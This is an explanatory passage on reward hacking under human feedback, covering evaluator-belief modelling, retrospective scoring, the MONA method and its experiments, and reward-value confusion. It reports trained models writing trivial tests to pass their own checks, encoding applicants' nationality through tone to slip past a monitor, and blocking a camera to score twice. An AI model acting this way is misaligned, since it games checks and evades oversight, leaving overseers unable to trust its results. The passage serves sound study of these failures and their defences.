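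The estimated return minus the true return always equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If RLHF prefers a policy that is truly worse than the best one, this difference must be larger for the preferred policy than for the best one. The preferred policy must therefore have at least one of two faults, a higher average overestimate or a lower average underestimate. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where chance plays no part in what the evaluator sees. The proof is about idealised evaluators and doesn't show how often the faults occur in large models.

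*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests, as a hypothesis rather than an experimental finding, that if supervisors reward false beliefs across many tasks, a model may learn the general goal of being as convincing as possible instead of just a single trick.

#### Modelling what the evaluator believes

By the end of training in the example, every empty log is the result of a hidden failure. An evaluator who realised this would value an empty log at −2. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the assistant's exact policy would be right on average, but they consider such a reasoner unrealistic.

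Designers could try to model what evaluators believe and work back to the returns that would explain their choices. Let q be the return of a quiet success and h that of a hidden failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean either, and values it at 4. Then 0.5q + 0.5h = 4. The true values, q = 10 and h = −2, satisfy this equation, but so do q = 4 and h = 4, and q = 0 and h = 8. The last pair would make hiding a failure better than succeeding.

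A second kind of log could determine both values. If the evaluator is 80 per cent sure of a quiet success after seeing this log, and values the log at 7.6, then 0.8q + 0.2h = 7.6. Combined with the equation from the first log, this gives q = 10 and h = −2. The belief model needn't be perfect. If the evaluator was really only 75 per cent sure, it would value the log at 7. Designers who assumed 80 per cent would then calculate q = 9 and h = −1, so success would still have a much higher value.

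Without the second log, more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, just as more data couldn't distinguish the two jobs with identical rewards in the first five minutes. Lang and colleagues find cases where the feedback fits return functions whose optimal policies are arbitrarily bad. Their analysis also assumes that the system can't change how observations are produced. An assistant that manages someone's savings and writes the reports on those savings would violate that assumption.

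### Should the judge wait for the outcome?

The simplest way to get the missing information may be to wait. A week after the installation, the user knows whether the software works and can give a low score to a failure that was initially hidden. In the discussion of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay on training by human feedback, the argument for retrospective scoring is that a later score can reflect outcomes nobody could see at first.

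Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a related proposal to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by showing evaluators the simulated outcome of an action before they rate it. But they warn against training on outcomes in tasks with many steps, because passing a late reward back reinforces every early step that raised the final score, including steps that merely made the score easier to earn.

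Multi-step reward hacking is an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high return. It can be hard to spot because each step may look harmless and an early step can disable a later check.

#### Training one step at a time

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In place of a return, the learner maximises a score for the current action alone:

score(s, a) = r(s, a) + A(s, a)

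Here r is the immediate reward, and the approval A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The sum includes nothing from later steps, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0, so any foresight in the learner's behaviour has to come from the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that must pass them. A judge checks that the test cases are correct, but not that they cover the problem. Suppose thorough and trivial test cases both earn 0.09, and the code then passes 60 per cent of the test cases if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the later reward to the earlier one, giving 0.69 for thorough tests and 1.09 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.09 when training the model to write tests, so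 training doesn't push the model towards trivial ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this test with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial language model. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it used a list already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model received a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The result held on average over ten training runs per method.

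In their second experiment, the same model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from the summaries alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model exceeded this score by describing applicants of one nationality more favourably, and a monitor for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

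It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to be secretive. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor so that it rewarded mentioning nationality, the ordinary model still conveyed it through tone instead. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates from the original experiment's released data, so they aren't an independent replication. Ordinary training ended with 91.5 per cent reward hacking and 7.7 per cent intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no reward hacking and 99.9 per cent intended behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked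 the camera, and the agent unlearned this behaviour. This is good evidence that MONA changes the incentive and doesn't just fail to discover the hack.

In a blog post about the method, also titled *MONA*, the team explain that they worked to make reward hacking appear and be easy to observe. The experiments therefore show that it can happen and that MONA can prevent it, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the team tested longer tasks only in the grid.

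#### What MONA gives up

MONA will usually earn less measured reward than full training, and some of the lost reward would have come from good actions rather than reward hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first thought was a mistake. An overseer who can't see why such a move is good won't approve it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring for reward hacks and fixing them was enough.

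An agent trained with MONA can still outperform the expert it learns from. If the approval equals the true value of following the expert's policy after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it improves on the expert's choice at each step. But this requires an accurate overseer. In the grid experiment, the agent needed to plan further ahead to solve the task when approval was noisier, and the hacking returned when it planned too far ahead.

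Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with one learned from examples. The best run showed no hacking, but only 11.9 per cent intended behaviour. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has hardly learned to do anything.

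The approval also can't depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by having a frozen copy of a model decide the loan, the agent again used tone to convey nationality, because this led the frozen model to the rewarded decision. This is a serious problem for step scores based on outcomes, such as Math-Shepherd's.

Whether to wait or score immediately therefore depends on how much the system can influence the later measurement. Waiting seems better for a hidden installation failure, which the user will discover regardless of what was logged. Scoring each step immediately seems safer when an agent writes its own tests or has access to the sensors. But neither approach prevents single-step hacks. A MONA agent can still write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns stored answers, or choose an action because it will impress the overseer.

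### Paying for steps that usually lead to success

MONA's approval is an estimate of value. Using value as a reward is dangerous in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner adds up rewards over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example, which could represent an agent applying for grants. The agent waits an average of 98 days for a call, drafts for a day with a reward of −1, and submits the next day for a reward of 101. Then it waits again. Its total reward is 100 over an average cycle of 100 days, or 1 per day.

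The agent can also keep drafting instead of submitting. With the true reward this is the worst possible policy, since it loses 1 every day. But suppose the designer notices that drafts usually lead to grants and gives each day of drafting a reward of 2. An agent that submits then earns (2 + 101)/100 = 1.03 per day, while one that drafts forever earns 2, so the agent stops submitting.

The mistake can be very small. Drafting has a true reward of −1 a day, but its value relative to a day of waiting is 98, because a large reward is close. A reward function made of 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value gives drafting 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 98 = 1.97, which is enough to cause the failure. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, makes the best policy for the mixed reward the worst one for the true reward if the final reward is large enough and opportunities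 to earn it are rare enough.

Human feedback can cause this confusion without anyone intending it. Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she likes the taste, or she may dislike it but want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clips they see. Marklund and colleagues instead suppose that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. They prove that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward is the value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

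These theorems cover a three-state problem and an idealised judge. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever it is hard to earn a large reward often but easy to stay in a promising state that gives no reward. They leave a general proof to later work. They acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, but cite a study of Atari games in which rewards learned from people were often highly shaped.

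The same value estimates can be harmless if training uses them differently. Potential-based shaping rewards changes in estimated value, so another day of drafting earns a bonus of 98 − 98 = 0 in addition to its true reward of −1. A MONA agent compares only its next moves. If the overseer's estimates are right, continuing to draft scores −1 + 98 = 97 and submitting scores −1 + 100 = 99, so the agent submits. If the overseer mistakenly valued another day of drafting at 101, drafting would score −1 + 101 = 100, and the MONA agent would keep drafting too.
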